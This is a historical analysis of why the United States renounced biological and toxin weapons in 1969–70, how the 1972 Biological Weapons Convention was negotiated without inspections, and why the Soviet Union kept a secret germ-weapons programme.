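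Nearly twenty years later, Wright thought the precise reasons for the decision were still unclear. She suggested that it was partly a compromise, in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military utility as a concession to his critics and kept the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The draft order supports her suggestion. It called first for sending the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, and second for preparing a statement of what the United States believed the Protocol did not prohibit, evidently meaning tear gas. Officials who cared only about ending germ warfare would be very unlikely to have put the second item so near the top.

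The compromise had limited success in quieting critics. A Swedish resolution at the United Nations stated that the Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare that act through their toxic effects on people, animals or plants, and only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against the resolution. But the compromise achieved its purpose of letting Nixon keep the use of tear gas and herbicides.

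Wright's account is more compatible with the one based on usefulness than it may seem. On her reading, Nixon wanted to give something up because of the war in Vietnam, and he chose germ weapons because they were of little use. She also thought two other considerations might have played a part. One was a fear that advances in biology would lead to new weapons. Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, raised this concern with the Senate a few years later in support of the convention. The other, which she called possibly decisive, was a fear that cheap weapons would spread to weak states.

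There is little evidence that Nixon gave up germ weapons to influence the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. These negotiations over nuclear weapons were just getting under way, and leading members of Congress in both parties thought the announcement would help the talks. The staff did mention "other arms control discussions" as something to weigh in deciding whether to back the British draft. The Soviet reaction suggests that Moscow read the gesture as a sign of weakness at home. The State Department describes a more modest diplomatic aim, to prepare the way for the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol and a treaty against germ weapons. The Senate approved neither during Nixon's first term.

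No agency outside the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive germ weapons programme, and the chiefs did not fight publicly for one. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision to give up germ weapons in his memoirs. Both men wrote at length about decisions they thought important, so they would probably have mentioned this one if it had been a painful sacrifice. But weak support for the weapons is hard to separate from their low military usefulness. The armed forces usually defend weapons they expect to need, and they may have defended germ weapons half-heartedly because they did not expect to need them.

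After reviewing Regis's book, Tucker wrote about the episode twice more. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) reconstructs how the administration reached its decisions and covers their unintended consequences. His later case study with the historian Erin Mahan traces the decision to a "confluence of international, domestic, bureaucratic, and personal factors", according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013). This explanation is less tidy than Ramsden's single overriding factor, and it allows for chance effects of personality, which an argument about usefulness leaves out.

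By Meselson's account, he ran into Kissinger at Boston airport soon after Nixon had chosen Kissinger as his adviser, and offered to write him some papers. In them he argued that a very cheap strategic weapon was against the interests of the United States. He also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says Kissinger told him that it made a big impression on the president, though nobody can test that story. Meselson's memory of the decision on toxins a few months later is harder to reconcile with the view that the United States gave up these weapons because they had little military use. He recalls Kissinger telling him that Nixon had cared only about the authority and credibility of the president.

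The causes had different effects, however. Without public pressure, the programme would probably have continued for some years despite its defects, as it had since the last review. If the military had not doubted the usefulness of germ weapons, the United States would probably have treated them like chemical ones, promising not to use them first but keeping a stockpile for retaliation. Low usefulness was in this sense necessary for the result but not sufficient. The claim that renunciation succeeded mainly because it sacrificed little of military value is too strong for 1969, though the claim that it would have failed if the sacrifice had been large looks sound.

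### The commitment trap

How much the United States lost by giving up germ weapons depends on whether nuclear weapons could replace them as a deterrent. Most people who call germ weapons redundant assume that nuclear weapons could do so at no extra risk. Sagan (2000), a political scientist at Stanford, challenged that assumption in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, which examined a policy that American officials called "calculated ambiguity". The United States had by then given up both chemical and biological weapons, and it hinted, without promising, that it might answer an attack of either kind with nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that this policy was unfortunate but necessary because the country could no longer retaliate in kind.

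Sagan objects that such a threat binds the president who makes it, a problem he calls the commitment trap. If an enemy uses germ weapons despite the warning, the president may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his own and the country's reputation for keeping commitments. Without the warning, he might have chosen a different response. The threat deters because it makes nuclear retaliation more likely, so its benefit always comes with a greater risk of nuclear use.

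An example with invented figures shows how the danger of threatening nuclear retaliation for a germ attack can outweigh the benefit. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10% chance that an enemy uses germ weapons in a crisis, and a 5% chance that the president would then respond with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is 0.5%. If a threat cuts the chance of a germ attack to 4% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50%, the overall chance of nuclear use is 2%, four times the chance without the threat. With other figures the threat could reduce both dangers, so Sagan's conclusion depends on how strongly leaders feel bound by their threats.

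Defenders of calculated ambiguity cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. Sagan replies that nobody knows whether nuclear threats contributed to Iraq's restraint. President George Bush had privately decided beforehand not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used germs or gas, while some of his officials hinted at the opposite. Memoirs of the period later revealed that the hints had been empty. Sagan expects this to make the trap worse, because officials will have to make more explicit threats to be believed in a future crisis. He adds that nuclear threats might increase the risk of an enemy using its weapons by accident, without authorisation or because of a false warning.

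This does not mean that the United States should have kept its germ weapons. Retaliating with them would have been slow and uncertain, a poor alternative to a nuclear threat, and Sagan himself recommends a firm commitment to rapid and devastating retaliation with conventional forces. If conventional forces can deter a germ attack, germ weapons are still redundant, but only for states with very strong conventional forces, which most states lack.

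The National Security Council staff's own claim also holds up better than the broader one. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, both sides would already have been using nuclear weapons, so a germ attack would not have trapped a president into using them. Sagan's argument applies to smaller crises with weaker enemies, where the staff had said least about what would replace germ weapons.

When they discussed chemical weapons, they recorded the argument that giving up the chemical arsenal might make the threat of nuclear retaliation more credible, since an enemy could no longer hope for a milder response. They listed this as an advantage. Sagan describes the same mechanism but considers it the main danger, because a president who has given up the milder response may have to carry out the nuclear threat.

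## Field trials and toxins: evidence that the weapons could work

The officials who advised Nixon in 1969 judged germ weapons too slow and unpredictable to be worth keeping. Tucker objects that field trials had already shown them to be fairly predictable. This is the most serious challenge to the view that the United States gave up these weapons because they were of little use. Nixon's decision to give up toxin weapons a few months later also challenges that view, because several of his senior advisers wanted to keep them in some form.

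### What the trials showed, and who knew

During the 1960s American forces ran secret trials in the Pacific and Alaska. In some, aircraft released simulants, harmless substances that stand in for disease agents, and in others scientists used live agents. The programme also staged mock attacks in New York, Washington and other places. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, concluded that the trials had demonstrated the "mass killing power" of germ weapons and shown that an attack on a whole city's population was feasible.

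If so, the weapons were reliable enough for at least one purpose. But the public evidence is thin. Regis's book describes several of the trials, but Tucker criticised it in a review for having no endnotes, which he thought limited the historical value of its revelations. Ten years after that review, the Washington Post journalist Hoffman (2010) wrote to Meselson in an email, *nixon decision of 1969*, recalling what Meselson had told him about the trials. Meselson had said that the government had never released a proper account of them, and that there were two versions of what happened, one of them being that the trials succeeded.

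The Pentagon presents the trials as defensive. According to the Department of Defense web page *Project 112 SHAD*, the department began them out of concern about the country's ability to protect itself, and held the trials at sea to find out how vulnerable American warships were. It did not set up an effort to provide details until January 2002, partly to help settle veterans' benefit claims. A government has an interest in describing such work as defensive, but the description may still be accurate, since the same trial can show a navy both how to attack and what to fear. A successful trial showed that an enemy could do Americans great harm, but it did not by itself show that the United States would gain by doing the same to someone else.

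Officials outside the armed forces knew at least the general conclusion. In an October 1969 draft of *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, they wrote that a germ attack could infect hundreds of square miles, but that the weapons were not generally considered useful where armies needed rapid results. The National Security Council staff thought that a secret attack might kill a large part of the American population. It is unclear whether any of these officials had read the trial reports, but they doubted the weapons' usefulness even though they thought germ weapons were dangerous.

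Regis did the same thirty years later. After studying the declassified papers and interviewing many of the scientists at length, he rejected two common explanations for why states have hardly ever used germ weapons. He argued that the fear of germs rebounding on the attacker does not apply to long-range attacks, and that dependence on the weather cannot be the reason, because gas depended on it just as much and armies used it widely in the First World War. He still called germ weapons "exceedingly poor weapons", because they are silent, invisible and slow, and so cannot shock an enemy into surrender with a display of force. Tucker was not persuaded, and thought an invisible threat might frighten people more. He noted that veterans of the 1991 Gulf War had described the threat of an Iraqi germ attack as one of the most stressful parts of the war. He added that silence and delay suit sabotage,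 so someone may already have used germs in a war without anyone realising the outbreak was deliberate.

They disagree about what wins wars, and no field trial could settle that. The trials bear on reliability and perhaps on control over effects, but not on speed, since people still take days to fall ill, or on whether the weapons were redundant. The trials also suggested that germ weapons worked best against cities, which American nuclear weapons could already destroy.

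### Useful to whom?

The claim that germ weapons had little military use can mean that they were useless to everyone, that they were useless to a nuclear power, or that American officials called them useless while fearing that weaker rivals would find them useful. Tucker believes the third.

The fear of cheap biological weapons predated the Nixon administration. Meselson told Statecraft that while working for the government's new arms control agency in the summer of 1963, he visited Fort Detrick and asked an officer why the army made anthrax. The officer replied that it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason to stop, because the United States could afford expensive weapons and its poorer enemies could not, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap one. He asked his interviewer to imagine that anyone could make a hydrogen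 bomb for a dollar.

Meselson made this argument in papers for the agency, whose director suggested that the White House look into it. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy. Meselson considered the argument unbeatable, but it had little effect for several years, until other events drew attention to these weapons. The fear of an equaliser was therefore probably not enough on its own to end the programme, but it gave officials a reason to end it once public pressure had forced a review.

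There is less evidence for the other half of Tucker's reading, that Nixon renounced the weapons partly to mislead other countries about their usefulness. A president with that aim would have said that germ weapons did not work, but Nixon said that they had massive and uncontrollable consequences, which might have made them more attractive to a dictator who wanted to frighten a superpower. His advisers hoped to influence other countries by example. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper he sent to Kissinger in January 1970, Meselson (1970) proposed that the United States discourage other countries from making toxin weapons by not pioneering the technology and by strengthening the psychological and legal barriers against it. He also thought that a convincing American renunciation would take away the oldest argument used by advocates of germ weapons elsewhere, that the other side was making them.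 Neither effect required other countries to be misled about how well the weapons worked.

The claim that germ weapons were useless to everyone is the hardest to defend. Although the trials were poorly documented, the government's own officials thought the weapons could kill very large numbers of people.

The narrower claim, that biological weapons were useless to a nuclear power, has much better support, though the staff made an exception for incapacitating weapons and some officers saw wider uses. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, an edited collection of declassified papers, mentions a retired general and former head of the programme who argued in 1964 that germ weapons could stop a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe. The United States might otherwise have needed nuclear weapons for that, so he did not consider germ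 weapons redundant. But he proposed using them first, against an enemy that could reply with nuclear weapons.

It is uncertain whether biological weapons were useful to weaker rivals. Officials feared they would be, but had little evidence. They knew of no country that valued a germ arsenal highly, though their intelligence was poor. They also doubted that the weapons were reliable, which is hard to reconcile with fearing them in a rival's hands unless a weak state would want them mainly to make threats. An enemy who sees a fair chance of losing a city will be careful, even if the attacker's own generals would not rely on the weapon in battle.

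Renunciation was more attractive to the United States because it feared that biological weapons would help weaker states match its power. This weakens the comparison with technologies in which the leading states expect to stay ahead. Tucker could also be right about the trials, and low usefulness could still explain the renunciation, if "useful" means useful to the state giving up the weapons.

### The toxin review

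When Nixon announced in November 1969 that he was giving up germ weapons but keeping chemical ones, he did not settle what would happen to toxins. Like chemicals, toxins cannot spread from person to person, but some cause the same symptoms as an infection. The UN Secretary-General's experts classified them as chemicals, while American military manuals had until recently classified them as biological.

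In December 1969 the New York Times reported that government agencies could not agree on whether the president's statement covered toxins. The State Department's list of documents includes a Top Secret Pentagon talking paper about the story. On 18 December Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff advised Kissinger that toxins were chemicals, and that the government should base the size of the programme on their "relative utility as chemical weapons" and their contribution to national security. On 31 December Kissinger, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, ordered a review of the subject by 16 January, including "the military utility of toxins" and their effect on the country's international position.

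The toxin programme was small. Wampler's summary of Guhin's memorandum lists 23,000 cartridges of a lethal toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one and tiny research quantities of others. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further development, so they were ready to give up the lethal one, even though the army had already loaded it into ammunition. They had some reason to keep the incapacitating toxin, since the army had promising trial results for it, according to the case study by Tucker and Mahan.

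The review produced three options:

- Option I kept the right to develop and stockpile toxins, however anyone made them. The Joint Chiefs supported it.
- Option II gave up toxins obtained from living organisms but kept the right to make the same substances by chemical synthesis. Laird's office and Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, supported it.
- Option III gave up all toxin weapons and allowed research only for defence and to guard against technological surprise. The State Department and the arms control agency supported it.

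Option II was less of a compromise than it sounds, because the United States could not yet synthesise toxins, as David Packard, Laird's deputy, acknowledged in a memorandum of 12 February. The Pentagon would have lost its existing weapons but been allowed to develop replacements. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, saw this as an advantage. He argued that the army would have no military need for its biological production plant at Pine Bluff, which would answer most critics, while the Pentagon could develop new capabilities later. He thought full renunciation would do little more to satisfy the critics and would restrict the Pentagon more.

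Gerard Smith disagreed in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* (Smith, 1970), calling the case for toxins "not persuasive" when the country already had lethal chemical weapons and planned more. He argued that keeping the option open would damage the credibility of Nixon's November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British draft treaty and complicate the Senate's approval of the Geneva Protocol. He also saw some risk that American interest would encourage other countries to look into toxins. The United States Information Agency, which promoted the country's image abroad, warned about the public reaction.

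Tucker and Mahan write that Kissinger was reluctant to give up a weapon that might prove useful. Meselson says that Kissinger's paper for the president recommended the middle option, and he guesses that the reason was more political, since Kissinger needed Laird's help on other matters and did not want a fight with him. Kissinger may have had both reasons.

On 14 February 1970, in Key Biscayne, Florida, Nixon decided to renounce all toxin weapons, including any that chemists might one day synthesise. This went further than Kissinger had proposed. The formal order, National Security Decision Memorandum 44, followed on 20 February. It ruled out making toxins for military operations, stockpiling them or using them in retaliation, and required the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to destroy the stocks.

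### How much the toxin decision proves

In one respect, the usefulness explanation fits toxins less well than germ weapons. In November only the Joint Chiefs had defended germ weapons, but in February Laird's office, the science adviser and apparently Kissinger all wanted to preserve at least a future right to toxin weapons, and Nixon overruled them. The army had encouraging results for one of the toxins, and supporters of full renunciation relied heavily on political arguments. If presidents gave up only weapons their advisers considered worthless, Nixon should have chosen Option II.

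But the toxins had drawbacks, and Meselson devoted the longest part of his paper to them. He compared lethal toxins with nerve agents, the most powerful chemical weapons in the American arsenal, and judged the toxins inferior in almost every important respect. Many acted more slowly, and a gas mask alone gave good protection against them. Nerve agents forced soldiers into cumbersome suits, and the main reason for having chemical weapons was to force an attacker's troops into those suits. Even far deadlier toxins would have been worse at this. Making toxins deadlier would probably have had only one benefit, which was that armies would have less ammunition to transport. Meselson thought this saving modest beside the thousands of tons that American forces were firing every day in Vietnam.

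He conceded more on incapacitating toxins. No satisfactory incapacitating weapon existed, and a toxin might fill the gap where ordinary chemicals could not, so an incapacitating toxin was less redundant than any lethal one. But he argued that the United States had promised to use such weapons only in retaliation for a chemical attack and had no major need for them in that role. The promise reduced their value, as it did for germ weapons.

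Meselson was campaigning for renunciation, and parts of his paper were too sweeping. He wrote that no nation appeared to have operational toxin weapons, although the United States had thousands of toxin-loaded cartridges in storage. But Smith independently reached the same conclusion as Meselson about lethal toxins, and the Joint Chiefs' lack of interest in them supports it.

Another reply is that the government could not have kept toxins without undermining its decision on germ weapons. Producing toxins required the same kind of plant as producing germs, so Pine Bluff would have had to stay in military hands and much of the work at Fort Detrick secret. Foreign governments would then have had good reason to doubt that the United States had stopped making germ weapons. Later events partly support this argument. In July 1970 Laird reported that the Pentagon no longer needed either the Fort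 Detrick laboratories or the Pine Bluff plant and would transfer them to the civilian health department.

This explains why Nixon rejected Option I, but it does much less to explain why he rejected Option II. DuBridge pointed out that Option II would also have let the army give up the plant. Synthesising toxins would still have involved military research, probably secret, but it would not have needed a factory that could also produce germs.

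The main objection to Option II was that people would find it hard to believe in. Meselson said in the Statecraft interview that if an army used a toxin in battle, it would be difficult to tell whether chemists or bacteria had made it. The rule would also have been a poor one by Scharre and Lamberth's standard of clarity, because it permitted or forbade the same substance depending on how it was made. DuBridge worried, conversely, that a ban on synthesised toxins would blur what counted as a forbidden chemical. But outsiders could at least understand a ban on all toxins. Meselson's paper quotes a Washington Post editorial saying that the president could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

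By Meselson's account, the section of his paper containing this passage decided the matter, and Kissinger telephoned around for a copy on the evening of the decision. Meselson has an obvious interest in the story, and he misquoted the editorial in telling it. But the diary that H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, kept at the time gives the story some support. It records Nixon boasting about the November announcement. Nixon thought that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could never have achieved it because neither the public nor foreign leaders had confidence in him. A president so proud of the announcement would not have wanted it mocked over a few cartridges.

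Meselson's story also supports the usefulness explanation, since he quotes Kissinger as asking, in coarser words, who cared about toxins. Nixon could put his reputation first because little was at stake militarily. He gave up a small stock, most of which his generals did not want, and the right to develop something his scientists could not yet make.

The main sacrifice was this future possibility, and nobody knew its value. Watts thought such uncertainty would make governments unwilling to restrict autonomous weapons. It did not prevent restraint on toxins, perhaps because keeping them would have done immediate political harm, while the military benefit was distant. Toxin weapons had no users, no large budget and no established place in war plans, so few people defended them. A government may find such a weapon easier to give up than one of modest value that its forces already rely on.

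In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept small quantities of toxins and germ agents, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The agency had worked with Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970 and had stockpiled agents for possible assassinations, including that of Fidel Castro. The delay before illness and its natural appearance are advantages in a secret killing. This is evidence that the weapons were useful to spies, though not to armies, and the National Security Council staff had not counted this use when they looked for a clearly defined military utility. It is less clear that the CIA kept the stocks because it valued them, since officials sometimes keep things because nobody makes them throw them away. The quantities were also too small to give the United States a usable arsenal.

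## The 1972 convention and the Soviet programme that broke it

The convention entered into force in 1975, the year a Senate committee found the CIA's hidden toxins, and made Nixon's renunciation an obligation under international law. The Soviet Union ratified the convention on the same day as the United States and Britain but kept its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention provided no inspectors who might have found the programme. The reasons governments accepted a ban they could not check go back to London in 1968, more than a year before Nixon's announcement.

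### Britain separates germs from gas

Diplomats had treated gas and germs together since the Geneva Protocol, and after the Second World War their talks on banning either failed. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, suggested dealing with the two separately, starting with germ weapons. The government explained why in a White Paper a year later, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019). Ministers thought that going beyond the Protocol would be harder for chemical weapons, and that international opinion on them was less clear.

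They did not mention usefulness in public, but it had come up in private. Wright, whose study of Nixon's decision appeared in 1990, later searched the British and American archives and presented her findings at a talk in Geneva. According to John Borrie's summary of the talk in Disarmament Insight's *How arms control's past shapes its future* (2008), Hedley Bull, an Australian political scientist who ran the British government's arms control office for two years from 1965, had suggested to ministers that germ weapons were not really useful. In Wright's view, Britain concluded that it and other countries could give them up without upsetting the balance with the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and could rely more on nuclear weapons instead.

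An anonymous reader who evidently knew the files posted a reply under Borrie's summary. The reader argued that Bull's whole office had written the report, that the report was only one influence among several, and that Britain mainly wanted to keep disarmament moving after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also places the British initiative soon after that treaty. The second-hand summary and the unsigned comment are not strong evidence, but they bear on different questions. Britain's wish for another treaty explains why it acted in 1968, and the low value it put on germ weapons helps to explain why it chose them as the weapons to ban.

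Britain had almost nothing to lose by renouncing germ weapons. Shortly after Nixon's announcement, a defence minister told Parliament that the country had no stock of them and gave them no role in its deterrent strategy (Hansard, 1969).

The American government was less sure. On 3 July 1969 its negotiator in Geneva, James Leonard, said it had not decided whether a treaty on germ weapons alone was desirable. He also read out a message from Nixon, but someone had accidentally left out a sentence about the "horror and revulsion" that gas and germ warfare aroused. Mulley presented the British draft a week later.

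### The Soviet demand for a joint ban

A letter to Meselson from the National Institute for Medical Research (1969) in London, written that May, describes an hour's conversation with Hope-Jones, the Foreign Office official largely responsible for the draft. Hope-Jones wondered whether the Russians might outdo the British proposal with a broader one that also covered chemical weapons.

On 19 September, the Soviet Union and its allies offered the UN General Assembly a draft that banned both chemical and biological weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, a short official history printed with the treaty's text, describes the dispute. The Soviet representative pointed out that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two kinds of weapon together, and warned that a ban on germ weapons alone might intensify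 the chemical arms race. The Americans replied that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, that many states kept them to deter others, and that these states would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else had. They said germ weapons presented "less intractable problems".

The Soviet position was partly propaganda, since it embarrassed the United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. It was also a reasonable objection, because banning a weapon that nobody wants while keeping one that armies rely on may make the second look respectable. France and China, which were not Soviet allies in this matter, raised similar concerns when the convention was finished.

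Talks through 1970 produced no agreement, but the British draft was expanded to cover toxins. Sweden suggested the change in April, the United States proposed an amendment in June, and Britain accepted it in July, as NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* reported from Geneva. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand and introduced a draft limited to germ weapons and toxins. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts.

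Why Moscow changed its mind remains unclear. Goldblat (1997) thought in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the American renunciation had made the change easier. The Soviet government may also have meant to keep making germ weapons and had nothing to lose by promising not to, as long as nobody could check.

### The terms

A comparison of the British draft with the final text makes it easier to see what each side gained.

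| | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Forbidden outright | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| Toxins | Not covered | Covered, whatever their origin |
| Research | Forbidden if aimed at making the weapons | Not mentioned, though development is forbidden |
| Destroying stocks | Within three months | Within nine months |
| Complaint of an attack | UN Secretary-General investigates and reports to the Security Council | Security Council decides whether to investigate |
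| Complaint of secret production | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons | Promise to negotiate on strengthening limits on their use | Promise to negotiate a ban on making and holding them |

The Soviet Union therefore got a firmer promise on chemical weapons, and the British lost their most practical safeguard. Under the draft, a country that believed it was under germ attack could have gone straight to the Secretary-General, who would have arranged in advance to investigate without delay. Under the convention it must go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. During the negotiations someone suggested that the five permanent members at least partly give up the veto in such cases, but the idea was not adopted.

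Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep weapons and equipment designed to deliver germ agents or toxins, as well as the agents and toxins themselves "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this test a general purpose criterion, because legality depends on the reason for holding an agent, not on which agent it is. New discoveries therefore fall under the ban automatically. The negotiators also made clear that "protective" purposes covered such things as masks, filters and detectors, but not keeping agents for retaliation or deterrence. That ruled out the main argument the American Joint Chiefs had made for their arsenal.

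The disadvantage is that a purpose is hard to see. Goldblat pointed out that parties have no agreed standard for how much of an agent a country may need. He added that they do not have to declare what they hold, which laboratories they run or whether they once had the weapons. Nor do they have to prove that they destroyed anything when they join. He wrote that the United States was the only state to announce that it had destroyed a stockpile.

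A state that suspects another can consult it first, but a complaint to the Security Council must include all possible evidence. Few countries can collect such evidence, and those that can may prefer not to reveal how they got it.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

British ministers had ruled out routine inspections from the beginning. According to Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, George Thomson told Parliament that inspection of biological installations would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states". The main one was the Soviet Union. Even for a ban on nuclear tests, which are far easier to detect than germs, it had offered three on-site inspections and then withdrawn the offer in 1963.

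Wright thinks this was a convenient excuse. She found signs in the archives that Britain and the United States had their own reasons to avoid inspection, namely secret work they might want to protect and concern for their companies' commercial information. The anonymous writer who replied to her disagrees, saying that British experts at the time simply thought a ban could not be verified and regarded investigation after an alleged attack as the best available substitute. Britain fought to the end to keep investigation, but the Americans stopped supporting it once the Soviet Union had accepted a separate treaty.

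The negotiating record fits the reply, at least for Britain. According to an account published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, private American-Soviet talks between April and August 1971 "gutted" the draft of many of its strong points. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists newspaper headlines from August 1971 reporting that Britain had refused to sponsor the result and that Britain and Canada were proposing changes.

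Low military usefulness had its clearest effect when Washington insisted on reliable assurance about chemical weapons but asked for none about germ weapons. Both kinds were hard to inspect, and Moscow disliked inspectors in both cases, so neither difficulty explains why the Americans signed the germ weapons treaty but waited for a chemical one. They had already given up germ weapons unconditionally and saw no need to match a Soviet arsenal, so they could accept a treaty that was unlikely to expose one. CBW Events' *1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC/BTWC)* records that many governments reasoned in much the same way and expected a quick agreement on germ weapons because a ban did not need intrusive verification.

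They assumed that every government valued the weapons as little as Washington did, and they considered only what inspectors might find in the Soviet Union. They overlooked that inspectors could also have shown Moscow that the Americans had really stopped.

The UN General Assembly commended the convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and passed its own law against biological weapons the following June. China called the treaty a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons. The American Senate held it up for more than two years because of a dispute over the Geneva Protocol, not over inspections. Senators first wanted to settle whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using. They approved both treaties unanimously in December 1974.

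### The Soviet programme

According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, the arms control community largely believed that germ warfare was over. The Soviet government falsely declared that it had no banned agents, weapons or equipment.

The Soviet programme lasted more than six decades, according to Cross and Carus, and probably produced effective munitions. Most other countries' programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced a weapon that worked. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have learned how to spread agents on a large scale. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the best-known history, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a great expansion after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian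 pharmaceutical enterprise.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson later led a team that traced the deaths to the plant, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. American intelligence agencies suspected a breach of the convention but badly underestimated the programme's size. Cross and Carus cite a former head of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the agencies' joint assessments, who called this their most significant failure of the Cold War.

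Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992 and said that it had ended. The newspaper Izvestiya reported his order under the headline "Yeltsin Bans Work on Bacteriological Weapons – This Means Work Was Under Way", according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. But American officials reported in April 2025 that Russia still had an offensive programme and that North Korea had one too.

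### Why Moscow kept a weapon that Washington thought useless

Soviet officials may have believed that Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. American intelligence may have encouraged this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian who had served in the CIA and the State Department, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that it had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret germ programme that continued after 1969.

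If Garthoff is right, the United States helped to undermine its own renunciation, and a treaty with inspections might have repaired some of the damage. But disinformation could not have started the Soviet programme, which began in the 1920s, and no published Soviet record shows that the false reports led to its expansion. Alibek joined in 1975, after the leadership had taken the main decisions, so he is a better witness to what the staff believed than to why the government acted. Officials also use intelligence to justify what they already want to do. Cross and Carus think this happened in the United States in the 1940s, when poorly sourced reports of German germ weapons justified the American programme but did not really drive it.

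A second possibility is that Moscow saw a use for germ weapons that Washington did not. Twenty years of costly cheating suggest this. Alibek held that nuclear weapons destroy everything while germ weapons kill people in great numbers, so in his view one did not make the other redundant. Soviet planners may also have been readier than the Americans to strike first, in which case the delay before germ weapons take effect would have worried them less.

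It is unclear how the Soviet armed forces meant to use their germ weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found so little about doctrine, the principles by which armed forces plan to use a weapon, that Cross and Carus question whether the Soviet military ever had one for germ weapons on the battlefield. An army normally writes manuals, trains units and runs exercises for a weapon it relies on. But the lack of evidence is less telling here than it would be for tanks, because the Russian military archives on the subject are closed and, as Cross and Carus themselves stress, states hide their germ programmes so well that outsiders rarely see budgets, decisions or doctrine.

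They prefer a third explanation, in which ministries and scientists kept the programme going. In their view, internal politics, bureaucratic interests and perceptions of threat mainly drove the few large programmes, including the American one. Influential scientists often persuaded governments to start, with only vague ideas of what the weapons were for, and in some programmes people looked for a military purpose afterwards.

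The comparison with the United States makes this persuasive. The American programme also survived for years on weak military arguments, until public and congressional pressure forced officials to ask what the weapons were for. Nobody could do that in the Soviet Union, where the press could not report the programme and no legislature could cut its budget. The programme became even more secret after 1972 because it was then illegal. On this view, a weapon with little military use is easy to give up once somebody asks what it is for, but secrecy can prevent anyone from asking.

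The explanations overlap, and the evidence does not allow a firm ranking. Suspicion of the Americans and the hope that germ weapons might prove decisive would both have helped any ministry that wanted money for such weapons. The bureaucratic explanation accounts best for a large programme with no visible doctrine, but it is also the hardest to disprove, since almost any weapon has a ministry that supports it.

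The convention is weak whichever of them is right. When the chance of detection is close to zero, a ban holds only for governments that would gain nothing by cheating. A modest expected benefit was enough for the Soviet leaders to keep germ weapons, even if most of it went to the institutes. The lack of inspectors made no difference to Britain's conduct, because Britain had no such weapons and wanted none.

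The American reaction, by contrast, supports the judgement of 1969. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, yet it did not resume making germ weapons. Cross and Carus report that in recent years no state threatened by another's suspected germ weapons has started its own programme in response. The convention survived the Soviet programme, the largest known violation of any disarmament treaty, largely because the states it threatened did not want germ weapons themselves.

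### Low usefulness against the taboo

The number of past programmes is the main evidence in Cross and Carus's dispute with Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, cites what its editors consider the most thorough open study. That study found that, of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 never had one. Cross and Carus also count about two dozen programmes.

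They attribute the small number of programmes mainly to the weapons' low usefulness. They argue that states would have used biological weapons in war if they were useful, but only Japan has done so on a large scale, in its attacks on China. They also argue that the norm against these weapons cannot be what keeps the number of programmes down, because the norm has come under more strain in recent years and the number has not risen.

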